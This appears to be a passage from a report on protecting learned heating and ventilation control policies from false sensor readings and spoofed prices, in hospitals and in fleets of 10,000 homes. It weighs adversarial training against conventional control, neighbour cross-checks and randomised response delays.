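A hospital faces more determined attackers, including criminals who want a ransom, and its patients may be unable to leave a cold or badly ventilated room. A 5% higher energy bill matters less than one failure in an operating theatre. Adversarial training reduces harm on average but guarantees nothing, so it would be safer to keep critical rooms under conventional control, with independent sensors and alarms, and let the learned policy manage offices and corridors. The learned policy should not control minimum ventilation rates in any room. None of the studies described here tested these defences in a hospital, so this advice rests on the physics and on the consequences of failure.

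A company that runs the same policy in 10,000 houses pays for the extra computing for adversarial training only once, so that expense hardly matters. The lost efficiency matters more, since a 5% loss would cost about $250,000 a season across all the houses. But an attacker who finds one weakness can use it in every house, and a false price could make all the heat pumps start together. The company could train the policy only against false prices and forecasts, where robustness is more likely to sacrifice little efficiency, and rely on local checks to catch false readings from each house's room sensor.

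A large portfolio also allows defences that a single house can't use. The company can compare outdoor readings from hundreds of nearby houses, so one false reading stands out. It can delay each heat pump's response to a new price by a random time of up to half an hour, which spreads out the load even if the price is false. These defences should run partly in the houses, because an intruder in the company's central system could switch off any that run only there.
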